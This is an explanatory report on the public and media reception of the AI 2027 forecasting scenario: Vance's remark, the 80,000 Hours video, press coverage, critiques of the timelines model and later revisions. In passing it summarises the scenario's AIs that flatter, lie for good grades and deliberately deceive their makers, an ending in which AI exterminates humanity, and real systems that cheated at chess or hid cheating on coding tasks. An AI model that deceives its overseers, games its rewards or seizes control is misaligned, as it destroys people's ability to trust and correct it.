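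The transcript best supports Pethokoukis's wording, as long as the writer adds that Vance did not name the paper. "Claims to have read" is also accurate, though "claims" suggests a doubt that the transcript gives no particular reason for. The Guardian was right to be careful about the identification, but its phrase leaves out the more interesting part, that Vance said he had read the paper. Axios may well be right too, but the only evidence in the transcript is one sentence from a politician who was being agreeable to his host, about a text that takes several hours to read.

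### Did it do any good?

People who care about AI safety have argued online about whether the mention was good news. One critic of the scenario thought the mention showed a complete failure. If the goal was to get the White House to take a pause seriously, the critic argued, AI 2027 had instead given it a story in which pausing means losing to China. Most of the plot is about a race with a Chinese company, and only an American company ever builds an aligned AI, so a reader could conclude that safety and beating China are the same thing. The critic suspected that rewriting the text to be more entertaining had made this worse.

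A defender replied that American officials had seen new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, long before AI 2027. The defender therefore thought that getting a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable was a big achievement for any piece of writing. The critic still held that policymakers who are offered a choice between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China.

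The critic's one strong piece of evidence from the transcript is that China was the first thing Vance thought of when he tried to explain his answer. It is much weaker evidence that he learned this from AI 2027, because he didn't say so and Douthat had just mentioned the arms race in the question. Vance had also made a similar argument in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, when he told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

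Vance's fear also doesn't come true in the story. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down its best model and uses its US rivals' chips to stay ahead of China. In the race ending, the US doesn't pause, and nearly everyone dies. Mowshowitz made part of this point when he suggested that the US might get into a strong enough position to pause, as it does in AI 2027. Kokotajlo himself made the clearest argument that a country that holds back will be dominated, on the podcast that Vance said he had not heard. But he was discussing whether to use a superintelligence that already exists, not whether to stop building one. The critic could still answer that readers remember the race better than the details of who got whose chips. That is plausible, but one reader's answer isn't enough to show it.

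The defender's case has a different problem, which is that Douthat asked whether the government was *capable* of pausing, not whether it should or whether Vance would support it. Someone firmly against a pause could answer "I don't know" to that question, and so could someone who would like one but doubts that it can be done. Mowshowitz read the answer generously, as an "opening bid" from someone who would pause if it was necessary and China did too, and thought it much better than he would have expected. But Vance only asked what China would do, and never said he would pause on those terms.

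Vance didn't dismiss the idea, and he sounded more open than he had in Paris. It is impossible to tell whether AI 2027 had anything to do with that. A relaxed conversation with a fellow Catholic in Rome is very different from a speech to foreign governments, and he might have given the same answer without having read any of the scenario.

Pethokoukis turned to more practical questions. He opposed a "preemptive pause" and wanted American companies to keep going, with federal rules replacing a patchwork of state ones and faster permits for datacentres and nuclear reactors. He also thought the slowdown ending would be hard to bring about because both countries stood to gain so much from racing, so he concluded that America and China should start talking at once about what each expected from AGI and how they might react to it. He pointed out that during the Cold War, leaders on both sides were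 privately horrified by nuclear weapons and still misjudged each other. Such talks would at least be a way to begin answering Vance's question about China, which both sides of the online argument mostly treated as a reason for or against the scenario.

### What Vance has said since

Vance gave two long interviews in June 2026 while promoting a book about his faith, and mentioned AI 2027 in neither. In the first, The Diary Of A CEO (2026), the podcast host Steven Bartlett asked whether he was scared of what AI might do to the economy and to employment. Vance was still not expecting mass unemployment. He remarked that AI companies' chief executives have an incentive to make dystopian predictions, because frightening people is "a form of viral marketing" for a product. (This could hardly explain AI 2027, whose lead author gave up his job at an AI company.)

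He then volunteered two things that did worry him, inequality and surveillance. He said the Industrial Revolution had made the rich much richer, and that fascism and communism followed in Europe. He wanted workers to be able to bargain collectively with the AI companies, and doubted that governments could let those companies pile up trillions of dollars and redistribute the money afterwards. On surveillance, he worried among other things that an algorithm nobody understands might give people a score that determines what they can buy. Bartlett hadn't asked about AI escaping human control or about a pause, and Vance didn't bring up either, though he had an open invitation to name his fears.

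The second interview, *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, was again with Douthat. They discuss a peace deal with Iran, Vance's return to Christianity and his relations with the pope. AI does not come up, although Douthat had drawn out the original remark.

Vance did return to one part of the 2025 conversation, his hope for the Church. When Pope Leo published an encyclical about AI in May 2026, Vance said that what he had read of it sounded "very profound", according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo’s AI Warnings Profound* (2026), quoting NBC News. He also suspected that if people came through the AI age successfully, it would be largely because the pope and the Church were able to provide the moral leadership it needed, much as he had hoped in Rome a year earlier.

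None of these interviews links a law, executive order or other government action to AI 2027 or to Vance's having read it. Vance promised no action in May 2025, and more than a year later The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) reported that it "isn't clear" how his thinking might become policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs an AI programme at Stanford Law School, told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan even for AI's effects on jobs.

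## July 2025 to March 2026: a YouTube video multiplies the audience

The YouTube video *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025) came out on 9 July 2025, seven weeks after Vance mentioned the paper. Its opening minutes include a clip of his remark as evidence that politicians in Washington were paying attention. By late December the video had 8.9 million views, while the AI 2027 website had about 5 million users in the whole year. Many of those viewers probably know the scenario only from the video, so how it presents the authors' doubts matters more than how any newspaper column does.

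### Nine weeks' work

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made the video to launch AI in Context, a YouTube channel presented by Aric Floyd, a former actor. In their launch post, Floyd and his colleague Chana Messinger said they started with AI 2027 because they wanted a story that a wide audience would watch without knowing or trusting the channel. They thought a video about why AI might threaten human existence would depend more on trust. One reader had the opposite intuition, that a presenter who tells a story full of specific predictions asks for more trust than one who sets out a model with its assumptions and alternatives.

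The video took about nine weeks to make. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reports that the team spent hardly any time choosing the topic, three to four weeks on the script, three days filming, and four and a half weeks editing. They were still working on the script at the last minute and had to reshoot some parts.

Messinger put the direct costs at about $50,000 and the total at about $160,000, including about 450 hours of staff time. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, reported a total of $126,000, which they got from Floyd. Since the direct costs are almost the same in both accounts, the difference must come from how Messinger and Floyd valued the staff's time. Messinger's total implies about $244 an hour for the 450 hours, and Floyd's implies about $167.

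The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, a modest forecast for an organisation that could announce the video to more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers. By December the video had about 9 million views, 180 times the top of that range.

### What 8.9 million views amounts to

Messinger published her figures on 24 December 2025. Her table gives the date as December 2024, which must be a misprint because the video did not exist then. As of 10 March 2026, the video had recently passed 10 million views, according to Messinger and Floyd (2026) in *New Video*. It had therefore averaged about 370,000 views a week up to Christmas and roughly 100,000 a week after that. Even the lower weekly average exceeded the total number of views the team had hoped for.

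Messinger also reported 1.4 million hours of viewing, or about 9.4 minutes for each of the 8.9 million views. She separately reported that the average view covered 29% of the roughly 34-minute video, which is just under 10 minutes and agrees with the first figure to within rounding. Total viewing time was equal to about 2.6 million complete viewings (29% of 8.9 million).

The makers have not published the proportion of viewers who finished, and the 29% figure doesn't mean that 2.6 million people watched to the end. If one viewing in five was complete, for example, the others could have averaged less than four minutes and the overall figure would still be 29%.

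Floyd leaves nearly all of his caveats until after both endings, in roughly the last quarter of the video, so viewers who stopped early missed most of them. Someone who watched for 9.4 minutes would have reached about the start of 2027 in the story. They would have heard that Kokotajlo had a remarkable record and that AI was about to speed up its own development, but not that any expert disagreed.

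Each hour of viewing cost about 11 cents. Messinger guessed that it was between a third and a three-hundredth as valuable as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, so the equivalent of an hour's reading would cost between 33 cents and $33. She thought even the higher figure compared well with the organisation's other programmes.

Others disagreed about whether hours were the right measure. Abramovitch and Austin measured AI safety channels by minutes watched per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the message. In the comments, Jeff Kaufman said he would rather 100 million people saw a two-minute introduction than 4 million watched for an hour, although the second adds up to more minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure he agreed, since people seldom act on something they have watched for a minute. By Kaufman's reasoning, the many people who left the AI 2027 video early still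 matter a good deal, while Abramovitch's reasoning suggests that the 1.4 million hours are a better guide than the 8.9 million views.

### Other films of the scenario

BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), released on 1 August, lasts eight minutes and illustrates the story with scenes made by AI video generators. Gary Marcus, one of the reviewers thanked in the scenario, is the film's main critic. He calls the scenario "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon", though he likes how vivid it is. Thomas Larsen then describes the slowdown ending and warns that even in that ending a tiny group of people has enormous power. Messinger calls the film an "outlier success for the BBC" but gives no view count.

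The BBC made one clear mistake. In the race ending, the AI releases its biological weapons in mid-2030, but the narrator of BBC World Service's film says this happens in "the mid-2030s", after years of contented life under AI leaders. The film's YouTube description says AI goes rogue in 2027 and causes extinction "within a decade", which is true of 2030 but sounds like a later date. Three days after the film's release, Kanchwala (2025), in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, wrote in India's Free Press Journal that the paper predicted the destruction of humanity by 2037. That date doesn't appear in the scenario, and the most likely explanation is that someone added ten years to 2027.

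Independent YouTubers made longer versions, including Drew Spartz, whose channel, Species, released the 37-minute *AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover*. *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?*, an invitation to a discussion of the scenario, let people choose between the full report and a video summary, and listed Spartz's video and Floyd's. Spartz told Abramovitch and Austin that he had spent about $200,000 on all the videos on his channel, including a year of his own time. A commenter who reworked their data found that his channel got about 35 views per dollar, almost the same as the 36 for AI in Context. So the 80,000 Hours video was not unusually cheap for the size of its audience, at least by the autumn of 2025.

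The physics YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan also covered the scenario, in *AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future*. Messinger reports that it did 8.1 times as well as her average video. That is good evidence that the subject appealed to her viewers, but it doesn't show how many people watched unless her average is known.

The 80,000 Hours video also reached podcast listeners. 80,000 Hours began its own podcast interview with Kokotajlo by playing the video's whole soundtrack in place of a summary. The sceptical hosts of another podcast, Increments, devoted an episode called *Disbelieving AI 2027* to the video. Although the title names the scenario, the hosts were reacting to Floyd's version of it, including the blocks he uses to show computing power.

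### Audience by format

The next table puts the main formats together. The last column is there because each figure counts something different.

| Format | Example | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | ai-2027.com | About 5 million users in 2025 | Browsers that opened the site |
| YouTube documentary | 80,000 Hours | 8.9 million views by December 2025; over 10 million by March 2026 | Viewings, averaging about 9.4 minutes in December |
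| YouTube documentary | Species | – | – |
| YouTube documentary | Mithuna Yoganathan | 8.1 times her average | Success relative to her other videos |
| Broadcaster's film | BBC World Service | – | – |
| YouTube interview | Patel | 333,200 views | Viewings of any length, without podcast apps |
| Newspaper column | New York Times | – | – |
| Email newsletter | 80,000 Hours' announcement of its video | More than 500,000 subscribers | People who received it, whether or not they opened it |
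| Tabletop exercise | AI Futures Project | Fewer than 500 people by spring 2025 | Players who took part for about four hours |

Adding the website's 5 million users to the video's 8.9 million views does not give the number of people who had come across AI 2027 by the end of 2025. Someone who watches the video in two sittings and then follows a link to the scenario counts as two views and one website user. This overlap could be large, because the 80,000 Hours newsletter that announced the video, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, also recommended reading the scenario. The sum could also miss people, since a family or class that watches together may count as one view.

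Nobody outside YouTube can easily correct for this. In the discussion of Abramovitch and Austin's estimates, Austin pointed out that creators know how many views each video gets but not how many different people watch it. The safest conclusion is that the scenario reached several million people, and that the video accounted for a large share of them. The website's figures don't include reading time, so it is also impossible to tell whether the public spent longer on the video or the text.

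### What the video kept and cut

Floyd's video faithfully summarizes the scenario's plot. He covers each generation of OpenBrain's AI, the Chinese theft, the leaked memo, the 6–4 vote and both endings. He also asks viewers to pause and decide how they would vote. But the AI Futures Project wrote of the scenario in *Our first project* that "summaries don't really do it justice", because the point was to work things out in detail.

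He spends much of the remaining time explaining the basics to newcomers. He stacks blocks to show how much computing power each successive model used, and uses the spread of Covid-19 in March 2020 to show why accelerating growth surprises people. His account of misalignment is clearer than the scenario's. He explains that Agent-2 shares its makers' goals but flatters them. Agent-3 has developed different goals and lies to get good grades, but doesn't see humans as enemies. Agent-4 understands that its goals conflict with those of humans and deliberately deceives them.

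Floyd describes human extinction less graphically than the scenario does. In the scenario, a dozen biological weapons silently infect almost everyone, a chemical spray triggers them, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors. Floyd leaves out the weapons and the date. He says there is "no sudden apocalypse" when the last AI takes charge, and then that humanity dies out because it is in the way, just as people killed chimpanzees to build Kinshasa. This probably makes the ending easier to believe, but it also removes one of the scenario's more checkable claims.

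More importantly, the video doesn't mention the scenario's five research supplements, although Floyd calls the report thoroughly researched. Scott Alexander had already complained in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people had missed the supplements, which he thought made the scenario more than a "cool story". Viewers wouldn't learn from the video that a timelines model existed, let alone that its authors had conceded problems with it.

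### How it presented uncertainty

Floyd said it was "very unlikely" that events would unfold exactly as the authors described, and that the scenario was "not prophecy". He also said that the race ending was the authors' best guess, and that the humans in the slowdown ending got lucky.

He also included several critics. One called the ease of alignment in the slowdown ending a "fantasy story". Another thought the public would never accept either ending unless democracy had collapsed. A third had heard for 12 to 15 years that AGI was imminent and expected it to take at least another decade. Others thought the final leap to superintelligence would take longer than AI 2027 describes, or preferred a date of about 2031.

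Viewers heard the last date, 2031, as an expert's objection to AI 2027, but it was also Lifland's median date for AGI. Floyd reported the "best guess" of Kokotajlo and colleagues but left out their footnote about medians. A viewer could easily conclude that the authors expected superintelligence in 2027 and that only outsiders expected it later.

Floyd was similarly selective about Kokotajlo's record. He listed the successful predictions from 2021 but none of the misses, and called Kokotajlo "very early and very right".

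### Complaints about the caveats

One critic argued online that the video should have prominently stated three caveats. First, the scenario depends on its authors' guesses, so people who don't share their intuitions have no particular reason to accept the conclusions. Second, the design of the timelines model largely determines its results, regardless of the data. Third, the forecast relies on METR's measurements, which several writers consider unfit for predicting future abilities.

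The first complaint is the strongest. The authors say much the same about their guesses, and the video could have covered it in a sentence. The second and third are about a model that never appears in the video and didn't produce the scenario's date. Still, anyone who wants to know why the authors believed superintelligence could come so soon will need to look at that model, and the video gives little help with that.

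The same critic thought the video exaggerated how much experts agree. After the interviews, Floyd tells viewers that "none of these experts are questioning whether we're headed for a wild future" and that they only disagree about when. That may be true of the people he had just shown, but he had chosen which experts to include. The critic pointed to a survey from late 2023 in which AI researchers' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's, depending on the question. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

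Both surveys are now out of date as forecasts, but they are decent evidence of what experts thought when the video came out. The second survey conflicts directly with one of Floyd's closing points, that there seems to be "no grand discovery" between today's AI and AGI. It conflicts less with AI 2027, whose lead author, Kokotajlo, was less confident than the video on this point. He told 80,000 Hours that he expected companies to automate AI research first, and that the automated researchers would then make the "paradigm shifts" needed for true superintelligence.

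Matt Reardon's objection was more basic. As Messinger summarises it, it was mainly that the video didn't make an argument. This seems too harsh about misalignment, because Floyd explains that companies train AI by rewarding behaviour that looks good, which can teach it to put on an act. He also cites real systems that cheated at chess or learned to hide their cheating on coding tasks. Reardon has a better case on timing, where Floyd offers little beyond rising trends and Kokotajlo's reputation.

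Messinger and Floyd, who made the video, later came close to agreeing. When they announced their third long video in March 2026, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they said they had been "circling around the central message" and wanted to go through at least one whole argument for why losing control of AI could threaten human existence. Messinger's retrospective also lists what YouTube commenters disliked about the AI 2027 video, including speculation, alarmism and the framing of the US against China, but doesn't answer those complaints.

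### Who watched, and what they did next

The video received 363,413 likes, 97.3% of all ratings, and brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers. One reader of the launch post who had already read AI 2027 found the video more emotional. Another person showed it to friends, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. Most people like those friends would not show up in the ratings, because only about 4% of views led to a rating.

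Messinger wrote that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the video affected their behaviour. She added that the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but wasn't sure what. An employee of a charity that evaluates animal welfare groups asked what the team was trying to achieve, and said that an impressive audience "does not equal changing the path we're on". Messinger replied in January 2026 that this was basically right: "we don't know how much impact we're having!"

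Floyd ended the video by encouraging viewers to learn more and talk to their families, and linked to courses, jobs and volunteering. One reader followed the links in the first week and found that three of the top five jobs listed were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies whose race the video warns about. The reader thought these roles should at least carry a warning. 80,000 Hours replied that the only jobs it advertises at those companies are ones it thinks contribute to safety, not ones that advance AI's abilities. Critics doubted that the two kinds of work were so easy to separate. The number of viewers who applied for any of the jobs is unknown.

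Messinger and Floyd admitted in March 2026 that they could have made the next steps clearer in their earlier videos, and they built a new web page to help people choose a next step. In January, Messinger had hoped to find a way to measure impact within a quarter or two. The March announcement gave new view counts for both earlier videos but no measure of impact.

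## How reporters, readers and critics summarised the scenario in 2025

Viewers of the 80,000 Hours video could easily come away thinking that AI 2027 predicted superintelligence in 2027. People who learned about the scenario elsewhere usually got the same impression. None of the ten accounts compared below says plainly that the authors' median dates were later than 2027, although a footnote on the scenario's opening page did. The authors were partly to blame, because they sometimes talked as though 2027 was simply their prediction.

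### Ten accounts, four questions

The ten accounts include Roose's New York Times column, as reprinted in The Star, the headline and introduction of Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, the BBC World Service film, and the opening of Kanchwala's article about that film. The other six come from a wider range of writers:

- Katzke summarised the scenario in April 2025 for the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.
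- Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, took it apart for an audience that already distrusts claims about AI.
- Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, reviewed it on his Substack newsletter soon after Vance's interview.
- The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* is a digest of what other publications were writing about AI.
- The journalist Leighton Woodhouse, in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, described how the scenario had unsettled him that summer.
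- *Superintelligence?* is an undated response to a video about AI 2027, posted on a University of Texas student's website when 2027 was still two years away.

The ten accounts, all in English, were hand-picked for variety, so the totals don't show how common an omission was across all the coverage. The answers for Douthat, Kanchwala and The Week cover only the headline and the introduction or summary, which is as far as many readers get. The answers for Bender and Hanna cover the episode's written description.

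| Account | Scenario or prediction? | Says 2027 was not the median? | Mentions both endings? | Reports disagreement among the authors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Star (New York Times), April | Both | No | No | No |
| Katzke, April | Both | No | Yes | No |
| Bender and Hanna, April | Scenario, as science fiction | No | No | No |
| Douthat, May | Prediction | No | Partly: utopia or death | No |
| Marcus, May | Scenario, as fiction | Partly | In a footnote | Partly |
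| The Week, mid-2025 | Prediction | No | No | No |
| Woodhouse, summer | Prediction | No | Yes | No |
| BBC World Service, August | Both | No | Yes, near the end | No |
| Kanchwala, August | Prediction | No | No | No |
| *Superintelligence?*, undated | Prediction | No | No | No |

Writers who called AI 2027 a scenario could still treat its date as the one the authors expected. In the column in The Star, Roose described it as "rigorously researched science fiction" with the authors' best guesses as plot points. That is a good one-line summary, but he also wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the next two to three years. This was true of Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028, but not of Lifland, whom Roose met on the same visit and whose median was 2031.

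Katzke gave the fullest summary of the plot. The newsletter reported the Center's own disagreement with the scenario, which was that deterrence could play a larger role in a race between countries. It left out the authors' medians. The Center's staff work on AI risk full time, so the omission wasn't just a mistake by people new to the subject.

Admirers and critics both made the forecast sound firmer than it was. Bender and Hanna described a story about the "inevitability" of AGI by 2027, which none of the authors had claimed. Woodhouse most admired the authors for leaving "no wiggle room", and expected events to confirm or discredit them before Trump left office. Yet the authors said on the site that their median was later than the story's timeline, and that the progress it shows during 2027 could take up to five times as long.

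The BBC World Service film, which put human extinction in the mid-2030s instead of 2030, was also inconsistent about that date. It opens with a utopia "about a decade from now" and says the authors predict that humanity will be wiped out within five years of it, which would be around 2040. The chapter list BBC World Service published with the film says 2035. The listing for BBC News' *AI and the Future of Humanity* (2025), a 24-minute programme broadcast the next day, is more cautiously worded, saying the paper forecasts how the rise of AI "may play out".

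### What the authors said themselves

Reporters had some excuse for how they summarised the scenario. When Roose visited the AI Futures Project in late March, Kokotajlo told him "we predict" that AI will be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The Star also printed the statement under the photograph of Kokotajlo and Lifland.

Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 the month before. About two weeks after Roose's visit, he told Hard Fork there was a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. An AI that is better than humans at everything must also be better at coding, so by his figures the chance of such an AI by that date was at most 50%. The words "or so" account for some of the difference, but "we" also included Lifland, whose median was later still.

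Kokotajlo was more careful at the whiteboard. He said that AI would be a superhuman coder in early 2027 "if current trends hold", and that the final step before superintelligence might come in late 2027 or early 2028. Roose's column included both qualifications, so it was more cautious overall than its most quotable sentence.

The website also mixed predictions with caveats. It opens with "We predict", but that sentence is about how large AI's impact will be over a decade, not when AI will arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their best guess and said their goal was "predictive accuracy", but in the same few paragraphs they called it "one of many possible futures" and said that forecasting superhuman AI was an impossible task. These statements were all in the main text, while the one caveat that would have corrected the date was in the first footnote. There, Kokotajlo and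 colleagues also said that they disagreed somewhat among themselves and referred readers to the timelines supplement for details.

By May, Kokotajlo was putting the caveat first, as he did with Douthat. But within a minute or two he was again saying "we predict", this time about AI that automates software engineering in early 2027. That is natural in conversation, where repeating "in the scenario" in every sentence would be tedious, but listeners could not tell whether he was making a forecast or describing the scenario.

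One of the authors later defended the choice of date in an online discussion. He thought it was fine to build a story around the most likely year if that year fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors were transparent about it. They used Kokotajlo's year because the scenario was supposed to represent his view, and giving one person the final say seemed better than "design by committee". The author conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for dates between Kokotajlo's and his own. He had given some weight to the argument that people needed to hear that things could get crazy very soon, but he said that how well the story would spread was not an explicit consideration.

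His condition about transparency is the weak point. The authors disclosed the difference, and Alexander explained it clearly in his launch post, but someone who interviewed Kokotajlo and read the opening page could easily miss it. The authors therefore deserve most of the blame for the first week's coverage, but less for the August coverage, since by then Kokotajlo had said 2028 on a New York Times podcast.

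### Who noticed

On 9 April 2025, six days after the launch, one commentator explained the distinction between the most likely year and the median using forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where the public forecasts future events. On both sites, the forecasts for advanced AI peaked around the end of 2027 but had a median of 2031. This made the scenario's date look less eccentric, because a large group of people with no connection to the AI Futures Project had also settled on 2027 as the most likely year.

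The commentator's main complaint about other coverage was that writers had buried the most important point, which was that the authors saw a strong chance of everyone being dead within six years.

Marcus found the evidence in the timelines supplement, which he called "hidden but thoughtful". He said that only one of its three forecasters gave the superhuman coder even a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, and that all three accepted it might arrive much later, even after 2050. He could have gone further, because none of the forecasters' medians was as early as 2027.

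### "A work of fiction"

Marcus had read a little of the scenario in draft. He liked it as a thriller and approved of the attempt to get people "off of their couches", but he complained that readers were treating "a work of fiction, not a work of science" as a forecast. He argued that AI 2027 describes one future vividly without estimating how likely the alternatives are. He compared this to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described a woman called Linda and found that people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the extra detail makes the story more convincing.

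He also argued that the whole story was very unlikely. He supposed that it depended on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, so the chance of all eight was 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. But he invented the 5% figure, and the result depends heavily on it. If each development has an 80% chance, the same calculation gives 17%. The developments aren't independent either, because in the story each AI helps to build the next one. And any month-by-month story of the future is almost certain to get details wrong, so we can't infer much from the exact plot's tiny probability about whether AI will overtake humans at about that time.

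Marcus made a stronger objection when he asked how each AI in the story gets built. Agent-2 improves by training on data that other AIs generate. Marcus accepted that this had worked in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody knew how to generate reliable data about, say, what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. The authors would answer that AI only has to master coding and AI research first, and that better AI researchers could then solve the rest. One of the main disagreements about the scenario was whether skill at coding would lead to skill at everything else, which Roose also doubted in his column.

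Marcus's last objection was political. He thought stories about imminent superintelligence worked as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a plot about the US and China would encourage hawks in both countries. Kokotajlo had worried about the marketing effect before he published. Marcus would have preferred an international research effort on AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

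Bender also called AI 2027 fiction. She and Hanna had been calling documents like it "bad fan fiction" on their podcast, and in September she wrote *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025) to explain the comparison and make clear that she did not think fan fiction itself was flimsy or unserious.

### The timelines model and the misleading graph

The most detailed criticism was titotal's (2025) *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, posted on 19 June. It is about the timelines supplement and its code, not the story. The author, a computational physicist who writes under that name, kept finding new problems and apologised for the post's length.

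Much of it concerns the accelerating version of the model, in which each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The total never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings are added, so the curve reaches infinity in less than four years no matter where it starts. For 2030 the formula gives a complex number, which makes no sense as a length of time.

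As titotal acknowledged, this doesn't automatically rule the curve out, because a formula can be a good approximation for a few years and then break down. But a curve that behaves so oddly needs evidence, and titotal found very little. A Reddit user had shown the oddity by changing the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the model still gave 2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder. If AI starts out unable to do anything useful, the most likely date shouldn't be a year away. Lifland eventually agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting point was very low.

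The critique also exposed a problem with a graph that the authors had posted on Twitter. It showed the tasks AI can complete getting longer until AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story. Readers would have assumed that it came from the timelines model. Lifland admitted that it was a simplified curve, barely within the range of the model's runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, which are themselves among the faster runs. He said the team had not checked this before the launch. He had meant to replace the curve with a typical run but ran out of time, and he thought the graph should at least have had a clearer label.

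Lifland replied to the rest on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty and dropped one of their arguments for accelerating progress, that companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal had pointed out, this suggests the opposite. If older models waited longer for release, the real gaps between models are longer than the gaps between their release dates, so progress has been slower.

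They kept their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland's revised model had later medians, but the probability of this was still roughly 25–40%. He first wrote that the critique was not strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

He also defended publishing an imperfect model, saying it was the "least bad" one available and let other people see where the forecast came from. Most of all, titotal was bothered that people were taking "shoddy toy models" seriously and basing life decisions on them. One reader replied by asking which less shoddy models people should use instead. That is a fair question, but people don't have to choose a model; they can also conclude that the date is very uncertain and plan for a wide range of dates.

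In the discussion, Lifland agreed that the supplement does not prominently show how much it relies on intuitive choices of numbers. He hesitated to add a warning because people outside the rationalist community might then decide the forecast was useless, when he thought it was quite informative. He acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning. A commenter under *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*, who had been involved in many of the decisions about AI 2027, thought the team had tried unusually hard to make it persuasive only if its claims were true, and had done nothing as crude as putting the word "bad" in a title.

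### How far the criticism travelled

No view count exists for titotal's critique of the model, but the post has a score of 286 from readers' votes on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The 80,000 Hours video has 363,413 likes, or about 1,270 for each point of that score. The comparison is crude because the two sites work differently and the post also appeared elsewhere, but these differences can't explain the whole gap. A reader who had commented on a draft hoped the post would get wider coverage but was pessimistic about its chances. Neither the BBC film nor the opening of Kanchwala's article mentions the critique, though both came out more than a month later.

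Marcus's criticism reached many more people in shortened form. The part of the film about it lasts 74 seconds, according to the chapter list from BBC World Service. The Week also used his essay, but changed how he had described AI 2027. Marcus had called it a "scary and vivid manifesto". The Week credited him with the observation that people were wary of AI, but used his adjectives to call the scenario a "scary and vivid" forecast, the description he had been arguing against.

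Marcus complained in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that leading podcasts, including Patel's show and Hard Fork, had refused to let him voice a rebuttal. Only his account of this is available. The New York Times did quote a critic, Ali Farhadi, in its first column about the scenario.

A large audience therefore heard general scepticism but little of the criticism of the model. One likely reason is that "it's science fiction" fits into a sentence, while the problem with the accelerating curve takes several paragraphs to explain and concerns a supplement that few people had heard of. Of the ten accounts in the table, only Marcus's discusses that problem.

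### Dread, helplessness and shrugs

Comments under articles, videos and forum posts show some of the ways readers interpreted the story. They can't show how most readers felt, because people with strong reactions are more likely to comment.

Several people found the scenario frightening or sad. One LessWrong reader was especially moved by the last two sentences of the race ending. Another person had been avoiding everything about AI 2027 to protect their mental health, and was relieved that Floyd's calm manner helped them get through the video. Kokotajlo told Douthat that the subject still sometimes gave him nightmares.

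Others felt helpless. A viewer of the 80,000 Hours video described a feeling of "oh gosh, there's nothing I can do", and worried that it would be worse for YouTube's younger audience, since many students would not graduate until after 2027. Leaving out the authors' medians could do some harm here, because a first-year student who thinks the authors expect humans to lose control in 2027 has little reason to plan a career, even one in AI safety. The authors' actual medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, which would leave most students at least some time, though 2028 would not leave much.

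On LessWrong, a reader who thought many people already felt hopeless about AI asked for a story about how things could go well. Another wanted a second good ending, based on actions the authors would recommend. The authors replied that they had tried to write one. A third reader took the plot as strategic advice. This reader thought the chip shortage caused by US sanctions would cripple China in so short a race, and wondered whether a Chinese government that believed the story should blockade Taiwan the next day.

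Many people were unmoved. One forum reader thought that explosive conquest of the universe had become a stereotype, and found neither ending satisfactory. *Superintelligence?*, written by a student, argued that AI models could not process enough information at once, and that more computing power would soon bring only small gains. The student still thought the video was somewhat important as a warning about ethics, but rejected the deadline: "But the world is ending in two years? Yeah, I don't think so." The student and the authors disagreed less about the date than the student thought.

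## November 2025 to January 2026: longer timelines, reported as a retreat

Readers who thought the authors had predicted superintelligence in 2027 were judging any later change from the wrong starting point. The changes began in the summer of 2025, when Lifland and then Kokotajlo moved their AGI medians later. Most newspapers didn't report this until January 2026, when several gave the impression that the authors had moved superintelligence, or even the end of humanity, from 2027 to 2034, a delay of seven years. But Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half.

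### Six months of revisions

Lifland was the first to push back his forecast, moving his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He did so partly because he had corrected the timelines model and partly because of what the AI Futures Project calls "downlift". The term probably refers to METR's finding, new at the time, that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2028 to about the end of 2029.

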